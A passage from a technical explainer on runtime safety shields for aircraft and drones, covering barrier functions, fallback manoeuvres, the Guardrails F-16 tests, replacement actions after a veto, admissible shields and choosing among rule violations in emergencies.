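Most aircraft have no such formula, and a grid soon becomes too large. The F-16 model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* uses eight numbers for the aircraft's position, angles, roll rate and load. A grid with 100 values for each number would have 10¹⁶ cells. Designers therefore use a smaller set that they can compute and that lies entirely within the recoverable set. This keeps the aircraft safe, but the shield will sometimes reject an action that would have broken no rule, which is called a false veto.

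### Barrier functions

A barrier function, *h*, turns the aircraft's state into a single number that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The shield then restricts how quickly this number may fall. Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

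*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1

If *γ* is 0.5 and *h* is 60, then *h* must be at least 30 after the next step and at least 15 after the step after that. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in one line that after *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − *γ*)*ᵏ* times its starting value. If the aircraft started out safe, this bound cannot be negative, so *h* can approach zero but never fall below it.

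The proof only works if some available command always meets the condition, so the choice of *h* matters. Distance to the boundary, the obvious choice, can leave the drone with no such command. With *γ* = 1, the condition is the same as the test of the next position. A smaller *γ* can fail too. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the blood-delivery drone is 40 metres from the zone. Holding 20 m/s for a second leaves 20 metres, half the original distance, so the shield allows the command. The drone may now travel at most 10 metres in the next second, but even with full braking it travels 17.5. No command meets the condition, and the drone will enter the zone. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns more generally that an arbitrary safety function may not satisfy the condition when the aircraft's controls have limits.

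A better choice is the distance that would remain after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*. When the drone brakes as hard as it can, *d* and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so *h* stays constant. Full braking therefore meets the condition for any value of *γ*.

With this *h*, the parameter *γ* determines how early the shield intervenes. Holding 20 m/s for a second lowers *h* by 20, and the condition allows *h* to fall by at most *γh*.

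| *γ* | Shortest distance at which the drone may hold 20 m/s for another second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 m |
| 0.5 | 80 m |
| 0.2 | 140 m |
| 0.1 | 240 m |

With *γ* = 1 the drone flies at full speed until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. With *γ* = 0.5 it slows down more gradually. At 60 metres, *h* is 20 and must be at least 10 a second later, so the drone needs to brake at only about 2.4 m/s². Very small values of *γ* make the shield intrusive. A shield that slowed every drone within 240 metres of a closed zone would be a nuisance in a city.

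A safety filter can also use a barrier function. At each step, the software solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one, as van Wijk and colleagues describe.

The condition has to cover the whole aircraft, since a rotor tip can cross a boundary while the centre of the drone is still outside. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compute a region of free space around a robot and apply the condition to every pairing of a robot corner with a region edge. A four-cornered robot in a six-sided region needs 24 conditions, however many obstacles lie beyond the region. They ran this ten times a second on a small ground robot's onboard computer. A barrier function doesn't account for whether a drone completes its delivery, and they point out that without directions from a planner, the robot may stay safely in its current region indefinitely.

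Checks at separate moments can miss a violation that happens between them. A drone flying at 20 m/s and checked once a second could cut across the corner of a closed zone and be outside it at both checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) prevents this with a stricter condition that accounts for the most the state can change before the next check.

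For a complicated aircraft, the hard part is finding a valid *h*. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes verifying one as notoriously difficult, especially when the controls have tight limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) kept simulated aircraft inside a geofence and away from each other, but left hardware tests and the formal treatment of control limits to future work.

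### Simulating the fallback manoeuvre

Guardrails, the system in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoids the search for a formula by using the backup method. The designer supplies a fallback manoeuvre and a small set of end states in which the aircraft is certainly safe, such as hovering outside the zone. During the flight, the software repeatedly simulates the fallback from the aircraft's current state. It calculates the margin to the limit at each moment of the simulation and keeps the smallest value. It also checks that the aircraft reaches a safe end state before the simulation runs out. In symbols,

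*h* = min(smallest margin during the manoeuvre, margin of the end state)

If *h* is zero or more, the fallback would work from here, so the aircraft is in a recoverable state.

Suppose the blood-delivery drone is 100 metres from the zone, and its fallback is to brake. In the simulation, its distance from the boundary is 82.5 metres after one second, then 70, 62.5 and finally 60, when it stops. The worst margin is 60 metres, the same as the formula *d* − *v*²/2*a* gives. Simulation also works for aircraft with no such formula.

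The simulation has to be long enough. If the simulation covered only three seconds, the drone would still be moving at 5 m/s at the end, and the software would treat a safe state as unsafe.

The fallback also determines how much of the recoverable set the method finds. Suppose the drone is 30 metres from a zone whose corner is 5 metres off to one side. It can't stop in time, but if it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can clear the corner after flying about 28 metres forward. Software that simulates only braking would miss this escape. Simulating several manoeuvres finds more escapes but takes more computing.

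When several rules apply, the software has to test the same manoeuvre against all of them. A drone might be able to avoid a closed zone only by turning left and avoid a helicopter only by turning right. If the software checked each rule separately, both would look satisfiable, even though the drone can't obey both. Guardrails avoids this mistake by taking the smallest margin over all the rules at each moment of the same simulated manoeuvre.

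The F-16's fallback is a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Turning around keeps the jet inside the geofence, and staying level keeps it between the altitude floor and ceiling.

A shield that issues vetoes can use the same simulation. It first simulates the proposed action until the next check, and then the fallback from the state the aircraft would have reached. It allows the action if the worst margin is not negative. For a proposal to hold 20 m/s, this again gives a limit of 60 metres.

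In the blood delivery example, this test would let the drone take the shortcut towards the closed zone until it was about 60 metres away, whereas the shield described earlier predicts the whole path and vetoes the shortcut immediately. Waiting interferes less, since the proposer may change course by itself. An immediate veto leaves much more time to find another route and seems better when the planned route is already known. For a learned policy with no planned route, only the later test is available.

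### Blending the pilot's command with the fallback

Guardrails doesn't wait for the last moment and then switch to the fallback. It mixes the two commands continuously:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback command

*λ* = exp(−*β* · max(0, *h*))

Here *h* is the worst margin from the simulation, and *β* is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has almost complete control. At the limit, *h* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so the fallback takes over entirely.

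Suppose the blood-delivery drone used this method with *β* = 0.05 per metre, and the proposer commanded a constant 20 m/s. At 100 metres from the zone, *h* is 60 and *λ* is exp(−3), or about 0.05. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² and the proposer doesn't brake, so the drone brakes at only 0.25 m/s². At 50 metres and the same speed, *h* is 10 and *λ* is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the drone brakes at about 3 m/s². If the proposer instead commanded 5 m/s² of acceleration at this point, the drone would still slow down, at about 1.1 m/s².

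The blend is safe in theory because the aircraft can't leave the set of recoverable states without passing through *h* = 0, where the fallback has full control and is known to work. It also needs much less computing than an optimisation problem. But blending only makes sense for commands that are quantities, such as accelerations or roll rates. A shield that checks commands like "fly to the hospital" and "land now" still needs a veto, because these have no useful average.

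### A racing drone at 104 km/h

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the method on a small quadrotor. The filter ran 400 times a second on a 10-gram microcontroller, and each calculation took about a third of a millisecond. A human pilot flew the drone at a virtual wall and tried to push through it. The drone reached 104 km/h, started braking 15 metres from the wall and stopped 1.7 metres short.

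In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was 70 metres up, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until it reached about 60 km/h, then recovered and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. Singletary and colleagues plot four other flights in which the drone approached a barrier two to four times per flight and never crossed one.

Two adjustments made the filter practical. The designers divided the margin by the drone's speed towards the wall, because 10 metres is plenty of room at 2 m/s but very little at 20 m/s. They also made the fallback move the drone slightly away from the wall. Otherwise the drone would have got stuck at the edge, where the pilot's commands have no effect.

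These are impressive results for such a small computer, but the racing drone was extremely agile. Stopping from 104 km/h in about 13 metres takes an average deceleration of over 30 m/s², and the drone tilted nearly 90 degrees to achieve it. The method can be applied to a delivery drone, but the stopping distance would be much longer. The blood-delivery drone would need about 83 metres from the same speed.

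### The F-16 tests

The team flight-tested Guardrails between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. They completed 14 test points over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot tried to break the limits.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the jet stayed between them. *λ* stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot kept some control, and *λ* fell quickly when the pilot turned back towards safe heights.

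In the geofence test, the jet flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails gradually banked it until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds. *λ* was close to 1 by this point, and the jet held its course.

The final tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and a cap on load factor, which is the force the pilot feels in multiples of normal gravity. In one, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the fence. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 *g*, close to the cap of 4. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The jet didn't cross the geofence or go below the floor.

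The aircraft exceeded the load limit by fractions of a *g*. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command. In its model of the aircraft, a capped command can't cause an overshoot, but the real control system responded in a more complicated way. The overshoots were harmless here, and a slightly lower cap would have prevented them, but they show that a guarantee that is correct for the model can fail on the aircraft.

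The jet also bobbed up and down mildly when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. As it neared the limit, *λ* rose and the fallback steered it away. *λ* then fell, and the pilot steered it back towards the limit. Van Wijk and colleagues reproduced a more severe oscillation in simulation, where an aircraft flying along a geofence rolled back and forth. They calculate the smallest share of the fallback that still meets the barrier conditions, instead of reading the share off a fixed curve. This removed the oscillation in their simulations and took less computing than the full optimisation.

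In a simulated pendulum, however, Singletary and colleagues found that the optimisation-based filter oscillated near the limit while the blend stayed smooth. Which filter oscillates seems to depend on how aggressively the designer tunes each one, so a team would have to test its own combination of aircraft and fallback.

Guardrails also intervened rather far from the altitude floor, taking control from the pilot earlier than necessary. A better fallback or a different blending curve could reduce this, but giving the pilot more control near the limit makes the bobbing worse.

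The simplified model is a more serious limitation for small drones. It treats the jet as a single point and leaves out wind. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated a similar aircraft at 200 m/s. A 10 m/s wind is 5% of that speed but half the speed of the blood-delivery drone. A shield for that drone would need to include wind in its simulation or use a margin large enough to cover it. It would also need to allow for errors in the estimated position, as *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does for the backup method.

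Fourteen successes are also a small sample. Even if the test points had been independent random trials, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at the 95% confidence level. The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a full-sized aircraft, but much weaker evidence of how often it would fail.

No AI system flew the jet in these tests. In theory this doesn't affect the guarantee, and a test pilot trying to break the limits does challenge the system. But a learned policy could issue rapid combinations of commands that no pilot would try, and these might take the aircraft into states where the simplified model is least accurate. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that AI agents have since directed the same aircraft, the X-62, in 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in 2026, so an aircraft for testing Guardrails with an AI pilot already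 exists.

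## What the aircraft does after a rejection

The command that replaces a vetoed action matters as much as the veto, because a badly chosen replacement can break a rule itself.

### Why "do nothing" is an action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that designers commonly include "taking no action" among the available actions, usually as a command of all zeros. Its effect depends on what the numbers control. If they set acceleration, the blood-delivery drone carries on at 20 m/s. If they set velocity, it brakes and needs 40 metres to stop. A fixed-wing drone commanded to a roll rate of zero holds its current bank and keeps turning.

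Withholding the command also has consequences. A drone that flies to waypoints continues towards the last one it accepted. Lee explains that when PX4 takes setpoints from a companion computer, it needs a signal at least twice a second and by default starts a failsafe after one second without one. The blood-delivery drone travels 20 metres in that second.

### Choosing a replacement

Suppose the blood-delivery drone is flying at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a wide closed zone, and its proposer commands the same course and speed for another second. The shield vetoes this because the drone would then be only 30 metres from the zone, and it needs 40 metres to stop.

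| Response | What the drone does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing new | Flies on towards the zone | Safe only if the old command is still safe |
| Nearest permitted action | Brakes at about 2.4 m/s² for a second | Uses up almost all the remaining margin |
| Next action on a ranked list | Takes the proposer's best acceptable alternative | The list may contain no acceptable action |
| Fallback manoeuvre | Brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 10 metres short | Interrupts the delivery |
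| New plan | Flies a different route to the hospital | Takes time, so the drone needs another response meanwhile |

Replacing a rejected action with the nearest permitted one changes the proposal as little as possible. But if the proposer keeps commanding full speed, the drone must brake at its full 5 m/s² from the next second onwards, and it stops almost exactly at the boundary. The method also needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to calculate for two velocities but has no obvious definition for "fly to the hospital" and "land now". Krasowski and colleagues point out this problem for systems that choose from a list of separate actions.

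With a ranked list, the proposer's second choice might be to turn left at full speed. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its turning radius is 80 metres, so the shield rejects this too because the drone would cross the boundary before it had turned far enough. The third choice might be to brake and fly back to the previous waypoint, which the shield allows because the drone can stop 10 metres short of the boundary. A ranked list is useful because the proposer has information about the mission that the shield lacks, such as which detour would deliver the blood sooner.

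A fallback manoeuvre needs the least computing at the moment of the veto. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is no time to work out the whole set of permitted actions. However, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a safe replacement may do the task poorly. Several replacements may be safe in the same state, and a simple shield picks one without considering the mission.

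In simulation, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing an unsafe action, moving it to the nearest safe one, and letting the learning system choose only from safe actions. They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simplified quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. The result is useful for training a policy, but it is weak evidence about which response would suit a delivery flight, where the aircraft has to reach a destination after the intervention.

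Only a new plan can get the drone around the zone. To make one, the planner needs to know why the shield rejected the old plan and, ideally, where the zone's boundary is. A sensible arrangement is to try the ranked alternatives first, start the fallback if none passes, and plan a new route while the drone slows or hovers.

### Filtering before or after the choice

The responses above all follow a rejected choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls this post-posed shielding and contrasts it with preemptive shielding, in which the shield removes the forbidden actions before the proposer chooses. In the game with a row of cells, a drone with 7 free cells and a speed of 2 may slow down or hold its speed but not speed up. A preemptive shield would offer only the two permitted actions, while a post-posed shield would let the proposer choose and reject the choice only if it was to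 speed up.

Preemptive and post-posed shields need the same calculation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from the same strategy, which permits every action that still allows the system to keep the rule. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield by selecting one action from a preemptive shield's list of permitted actions, keeping the proposed action if it is on the list.

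A pre-shield requires more of the proposer than a post-posed shield does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a "pre-shield-ready" agent as one that accepts a set of permitted actions and proposes only from that set. A planner that compares a dozen routes can easily do this. A trained network that outputs a single velocity usually can't, and neither can a person holding a control stick. A post-posed shield works with any of them, even if the proposer has no information about the shield.

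Filtering actions beforehand is also a simple way to enforce obligations. For example, when a drone can no longer delay a required descent, the filter leaves descent as the only option. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the same approach for moral duties: the agent chooses only among actions that violate none of its binding duties.

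Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether agents perform better with a shield placed before or after they choose an action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a preemptive shield outperformed agents that received a post-posed shield only after training. Krasowski and colleagues got better average results from replacing actions than from restricting the choice, but they applied both methods during training. Whether a policy was trained with its shield may therefore matter more than the shield's position.

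*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* considers two ways to train a policy when the shield has replaced its action, and with either one the shield has to stay on after training. The training software can punish the rejected action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or it can give the rejected action the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the policy may keep proposing forbidden actions because they were rewarded.

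### An order to loiter in a restricted zone

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, studied what happens after a correction when the planner carries on as if its command had been obeyed. Their surveillance drone flies over a map of 15 waypoints. A human operator gives orders such as "monitor this location", and a planner turns them into waypoints for the autopilot. The shield checks each waypoint against six rules:

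1. Fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. Do not stay where the radio link is unreliable.
3. Leave a restricted operating zone within two time steps.
4. Do not visit an adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
5. When a ground sensor reports a possible target, visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. When the battery is low, return to the landing site at waypoint 14 within ten steps.

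Humphrey and colleagues require a shield to have two properties. The first is correctness, which means that the commands leaving the shield *S* must satisfy the set of rules *φ* for every possible planner *D* that feeds it.

Minimum deviation means that the shield changes commands as rarely as possible, and only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. A command is wrong if the surroundings could then force the drone to break a rule. The shield must pass on every command unchanged until the planner issues a wrong one. It should then return to the planner's commands as soon as it can, but researchers have defined "as soon as it can" in different ways.

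In the example, the operator orders the drone to monitor waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone, and stay there. The drone starts at waypoint 3.

| Planner's command | Position the planner assumes | Drone's actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Fly to 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Loiter at 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Fly to 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Fly to 12 | 12 | 15 |

The shield accepts the first two commands. It rejects the order to loiter, because the drone would stay in the zone too long, and sends the drone to waypoint 15 instead. The operator then orders a flight to 13. The planner issues this as a single step from 12, but the drone is at 15, which has no direct connection to 13. The shield therefore sends it to 14, which is on the way. Before the drone can reach 13, the operator changes the order back to 12, and the shield sends the drone back to 15.

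By now the planner is issuing reasonable commands, but the drone can't follow them because it isn't in the position they were planned for. One forbidden command has led to a series of further corrections.

### Why no shield can promise recovery within *k* steps

An earlier design, the *k*-stabilising shield, guarantees that its corrections last at most *k* consecutive steps after a wrong command. No such shield exists for this mission because, for any *k*, the operator can alternate between waypoints 12 and 13 for more than *k* steps while the drone alternates between 15 and 14 without catching up.

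The earlier design also assumes that the planner makes no further mistake during those *k* steps. If it makes another, the shield still enforces the rules but stops trying to minimize its corrections. A tired operator or a faulty radio link may break this assumption by causing several errors in a row.

Humphrey and colleagues replace this guarantee with a weaker one. Where recovery within a fixed number of steps can be guaranteed, their admissible shield still guarantees it, using the smallest number possible. Elsewhere, it chooses the correction that would allow the fastest recovery if the operator and planner cooperated. In the example, suppose the drone is at 14 but the planner assumes it is at 13. If the operator now orders it to loiter at 13, the shield moves the drone there, so its position again matches the planner's assumption.

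In game theory terms, a strategy is admissible if no other strategy recovers at least as fast in every case and faster in some. It is reasonable to count on the operator's cooperation because the operator isn't trying to defeat the shield. If the operator doesn't cooperate, the corrections last longer, but the drone still obeys the rules.

A simpler remedy for part of the problem is to have the planner read the drone's position before issuing each waypoint, since the ground stations Humphrey and colleagues describe already receive it. The planner would then be back in sync with the drone after one correction. The admissible shield is most valuable when engineers can't change the planner or when the link back to it is unreliable. Feedback alone would not resolve the original conflict, because the operator would still want the drone to loiter in a zone it has to leave. Humphrey and colleagues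 expect the shield to let the drone return to the zone whenever the rules permit.

### The cost of computing the shield

An admissible shield has to infer which drone position the planner is using. After a wrong command, it tracks in parallel the positions that would result from every permitted command that might have been the intended one. Later commands rule out some of these positions. If the rules have |*Q*| states, there can be up to 2^|*Q*| combinations to track, so the upper bound on computing time is exponential, *O*(2^|*Q*|).

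| Waypoints | Rules | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.52 s |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 12 s |
| 15 | 1 to 4 | 23 | 28 s |
| 15 | 1 to 3 and part of 5 | 100 | 307 s |
| 15 | 1 and 6 | 115 | 690 s |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 122 s |
| 31 | 1 to 4 | 38 | 238 s |

The return-home rule takes a lot of computation because the shield has to count the steps since the battery warning, which raises the number of states from 16 to 115. The actual times are far below the worst case of 2¹¹⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁴, but Humphrey and colleagues report times only for groups of rules, not for all six together.

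The calculation ran on an ordinary laptop processor and has to finish before the flight. Waiting 690 seconds is acceptable on the ground, but if a new zone appeared during the flight, the blood-delivery drone would travel almost 14 kilometres before a calculation of that length finished. The map also leaves out wind and braking distance, so a real aircraft would need a second check on its motion.

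*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* avoids the exponential step because its shield doesn't track the proposer's assumed state of the system. It needs only the states of the rules combined with those of a simplified model of the surroundings. In the paper's example of a hot-water tank controller, this gives a game with 602 states.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automatically computes shields for systems that combine continuous movement with discrete switches, then compresses them to fit on a small onboard computer. It doesn't yet treat random behaviour systematically, which would matter for a drone in gusty wind. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses the need to explain to designers why no shield exists for the rules they have written.

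### A filter that falls back on the original command

*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) describes a filter for a fixed-wing drone in strong wind. A learned supervisor adjusts the mission's commands to an ordinary autopilot. At each step it has seven candidates: leave the command unchanged, raise or lower the airspeed by 2 m/s, raise or lower the altitude by 10 metres, or turn the heading 3 degrees either way. The filter removes the risky candidates, and the supervisor picks the best one left.

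The filter never removes the unchanged command, so the supervisor always has at least one option. Iscan and Temiz call this option "no-op", but the aircraft follows the original mission command rather than stopping or holding its position. This is a good fallback if the danger comes from the learned adjustment, but it would be useless for the blood-delivery drone, whose original command leads into the closed zone.

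Most of the filter's rules are not hard constraints. When the estimated risk is high, the software narrows the candidates to the unchanged command, a higher airspeed and a lower altitude before the filter tests them. At very high risk, only the unchanged command passes the filter's risk test, but either of the other two can still get through if it scores at least as well. The filter's one absolute rule forbids heading changes in severe wind when the aircraft is more than 10 metres off its path. This rule stops applying beyond 25 metres in the same wind, where the software bypasses the filter and uses a simpler learned supervisor because the filter's predictions are least reliable there.

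Iscan and Temiz compared three systems in 20 simulated scenarios of 45 to 60 seconds each.

| Measure | Autopilot alone | Simpler learned supervisor | Supervisor with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error | 338.6 m | 88.8 m | 44.8 m |
| Median path error | 170.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Mean airspeed error | 10.5 m/s | 15.1 m/s | 15.2 m/s |
| Time beyond load or control limits | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.33% |

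The two learned supervisors have the same median path error. Almost all of the difference between their means comes from two scenarios with severe disturbances, in which the simpler supervisor strayed by hundreds of metres. The filter removed at least one candidate in 12% of samples, but the aircraft spent slightly more time beyond its limits with the filtered system than with the simpler supervisor. The filtered system also ranks its candidates differently, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. The results are decent evidence that the filtered system follows the path better in a few difficult cases, but they don't show that the filter made the aircraft safer.

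### A shield for a learned policy

Lee originally relied on a learned safety layer to keep the forest drone away from trees. Five small networks predicted how the camera's view would change, and the software slowed or stopped the drone when their predictions differed too much. Lee traced 27 crashes and found that the layer was not braking the drone in the last second before any of them. Disagreement is a weak warning signal because all five networks can be wrong in the same way.

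The layer also limited the drone's speed according to the free distance in the current depth image. But the camera covered only 73 degrees, and in roughly a quarter to a third of decisions the policy either steered outside that view or had no valid depth reading. The speed limit was based on an assumed reaction time of at most 0.53 seconds. In simulation, the drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding and then approached the commanded velocity with a further lag of half a second.

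Lee therefore added the shield, which is deterministic and has no learned parts. It limits the drone's speed towards each of the 24 nearest points in its memory of depth readings. If *h* is the distance to a point minus 0.55 metres, the limit in metres per second is

min(1.5*h*, √(6*h*))

for positive *h*. At 1.55 metres from a tree, the drone may approach it at 1.5 m/s, and at 0.55 metres it may not approach at all. Any closer, and the shield pushes it away. The shield also limits horizontal speed outside the camera's view to 0.7 m/s, except when the drone is retracing its own path, and commands zero velocity if no new decision arrives for 0.3 seconds.

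When the drone comes within 0.45 metres of a remembered point, slowing down is no longer enough. The shield takes over and flies the drone backwards along its recent path at 0.3 m/s, because that space was free a moment ago.

The takeover manoeuvre was the most dangerous part of the first version. Lee tested that version on 36 missions. Successes rose from 7 to 12 and crashes fell from 27 to 11, but 10 of those 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the aircraft. In 8 of the 10 collisions with trees, the tree was beside or behind the camera. Lee then also applied the speed limits to the shield's manoeuvres and made it retreat more slowly. The second version had 20 successes and 9 crashes on the same missions.

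Seven of those nine crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Some may have been unavoidable by then, since the shield takes over only when the drone is already very close to a tree or has stopped making progress. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a fallback manoeuvre is safe. The shield has to predict the consequences of its own commands as carefully as those of the proposer's commands.

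The improvement doesn't seem to come from tuning the shield to those 36 missions. The success rate on the other 144 missions in the full test was 52.1%, almost the same as the overall rate. But these missions took place in the same forests, so they don't show how the shield would perform in a new environment.

### Correcting for one obstacle at a time

Lee's shield goes through the 24 points in turn. If the commanded velocity *u* approaches a point too fast, the shield subtracts the excess. With *n* as the direction to the point and *b* as the speed limit in that direction, the correction is

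*u* ← *u* − (*n·u* − *b*)*n*

This guarantees that the command meets the limit for that point, but the correction for the next point can undo it.

Suppose a drone is flying 1 m/s east and 2 m/s north. One tree is directly east of it, and another is to the north-west, in the direction 0.6 west and 0.8 north. The drone is so close to both trees that it must not move closer to either.

| Correction | Eastward speed | Northward speed | Speed towards the eastern tree |
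|---|---|---|---|
| Original command | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Eastern tree | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| North-western tree | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Eastern tree again | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| North-western tree again | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The shield has to push the drone partly east to move it away from the north-western tree. After the two rounds that Lee's shield performs, the drone is still approaching the eastern tree at 0.35 m/s. More rounds would bring this speed closer to zero. An optimisation that considered both trees together would find at once that the nearest permitted command is to stop.

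After these corrections, Lee's shield applies the speed limit for unseen directions and doesn't check the trees again. It bases its corrections on the drone's predicted position 0.4 seconds ahead, which accounts for the initial delay but not the slower response that follows. For these reasons, Lee makes no formal safety guarantee for the shield.

### Handing control back

The shield can return control once the danger that caused the veto has passed. If it does so at the same limit where it took over, small changes can make control switch back and forth.

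Suppose the blood-delivery drone is 55 metres from the closed zone and flying towards it at 20 m/s. Its proposer always commands it to hold its current speed. Whenever holding that speed would leave too little room to stop, the shield brakes at 5 m/s² for one second.

| Distance to the zone | Speed | Room needed to hold this speed for another second | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 20 m/s | 60 m | Brakes |
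| 37.5 m | 15 m/s | 37.5 m | Returns control |
| 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 37.5 m | Brakes |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 20 m | Brakes |
| 2.5 m | 5 m/s | 7.5 m | Brakes |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | Holds at the boundary |

The drone brakes, coasts for a second and then brakes to a stop exactly at the boundary. If the shield had kept control from the start, the drone would have stopped 15 metres short. Blending the two commands removes the sudden switch, but the F-16 tests showed that a blended system can still oscillate near a limit.

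A common way to keep a retreat from restarting as soon as it ends is to use two limits. Lee's shield starts its retreat when the drone is less than 0.45 metres from a remembered point and normally continues until the clearance reaches 0.95 metres. Because of this half-metre gap, a small drift or position error does not immediately start another retreat. The retreat also ends after the drone has retreated 1 metre or when the way back is blocked, so the drone may finish with less clearance than intended.

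After a retreat, the shield turns the drone towards the next waypoint and moves it forward for up to a second before returning control to Lee's policy. It does this because the policy tends to repeat its last command, so if that command was to stop, the drone might never start moving again. The shield also gives the policy the command it actually sent to the drone, so that the next decision starts from the right input.

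A delivery drone's shield should return control only when the drone is in a safe position and a new proposal has passed the full test. If the drone has stopped 15 metres from the closed zone and its proposer still commands a straight flight to the hospital, returning control will start the same sequence again. In Humphrey and colleagues' example, the planner and drone must also be resynchronised, or the next valid waypoint may be one the drone can't reach directly.

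Interactions between components can cause repeated interventions, as a poor return rule can. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose safety system slowed it down when it strayed from its path near an obstacle. Another component limited how fast the steering could move at low speeds. In a sharp turn, slowing down made the steering limit stricter, so the car followed the path even less accurately, which triggered the safety system again. The car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection, moving in short bursts. Each component worked as designed, but the combination of settings caused the problem. A fixed-wing drone could have a similar problem if its shield slowed it near a boundary, because flying slower reduces the lift available for a tight turn.

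A timer can detect some of these loops. If Lee's drone gets less than 0.3 metres closer to its waypoint in five seconds, the shield turns it towards the waypoint and briefly moves it forward. Missions that ran out of time averaged 3.1 such stalls, compared with 0.86 for successful ones. The timed-out drones were still moving, and half had reached at least 71% of their waypoints, but the shield kept interrupting their progress. Lee suggests that some might have finished if the policy or the shield had turned the camera towards the direction of travel before moving sideways.

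## Choosing when every available action breaks a rule

A veto is useful only if the shield can substitute a permitted action, and an aircraft in trouble may not have one. Suppose a power fault has made the blood-delivery drone brake to a hover 100 metres above a busy schoolyard, with about 40 seconds of power left. A road with traffic is about 30 metres away, and an empty apron (a paved area for parking aircraft) is about 120 metres away, inside the closed zone. The drone could reach any of the three, but the crowd rule forbids the schoolyard, a similar rule protects the people on the road, and the geofence forbids the apron.

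A shield that can only veto rejects all three actions. The drone hovers until the battery is empty, then falls onto the schoolyard at up to 44 m/s. Each veto followed the rules, but together they led to the worst available outcome. The drone left the recoverable set when the power failed, so the shield has no safe action to substitute.

### Ranking the rules or adding up the violations

With a strict ranking, the designer lists the rules in order of seriousness. The shield compares the landing places on the most serious rule first and uses a lower rule only to break a tie, so no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. If protecting people ranks above staying out of the zone, the shield picks the apron, because it is the only place that breaks no rule about people.

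Minimum violation means choosing the action with the smallest total violation. Landing in any of the three places breaks one rule, so a weighted total works better than a count. Suppose the chance of hitting someone is 20% in the schoolyard, 5% on the road and zero on the apron, and the designer sets the penalty for hitting someone at 1,000 and for entering the zone at 1. The expected penalties are 200, 50 and 1, so the drone again lands on the apron.

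The two methods disagree when the risk to people is tiny. A quiet footpath outside the zone, with a 0.05% chance of hitting a passer-by, would have a weighted total of 0.5. This is lower than the apron's total, so weighting favours the footpath. A strict ranking still favours the apron, because it accepts no extra risk to people to keep the drone out of the zone. That could be a bad choice if the zone surrounds a refinery where a crash might start a fire. Two risk estimates are also almost never exactly equal, so a shield using a strict ranking would rarely reach the second rule. The designer can treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but then has to choose the threshold.

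Weighting the rules has the same drawback as using penalties in training, because enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. The risk is smaller than in training if the shield uses the weights only when every available action breaks a rule and leaves delivery time out of the total.

### Exceptions written in advance

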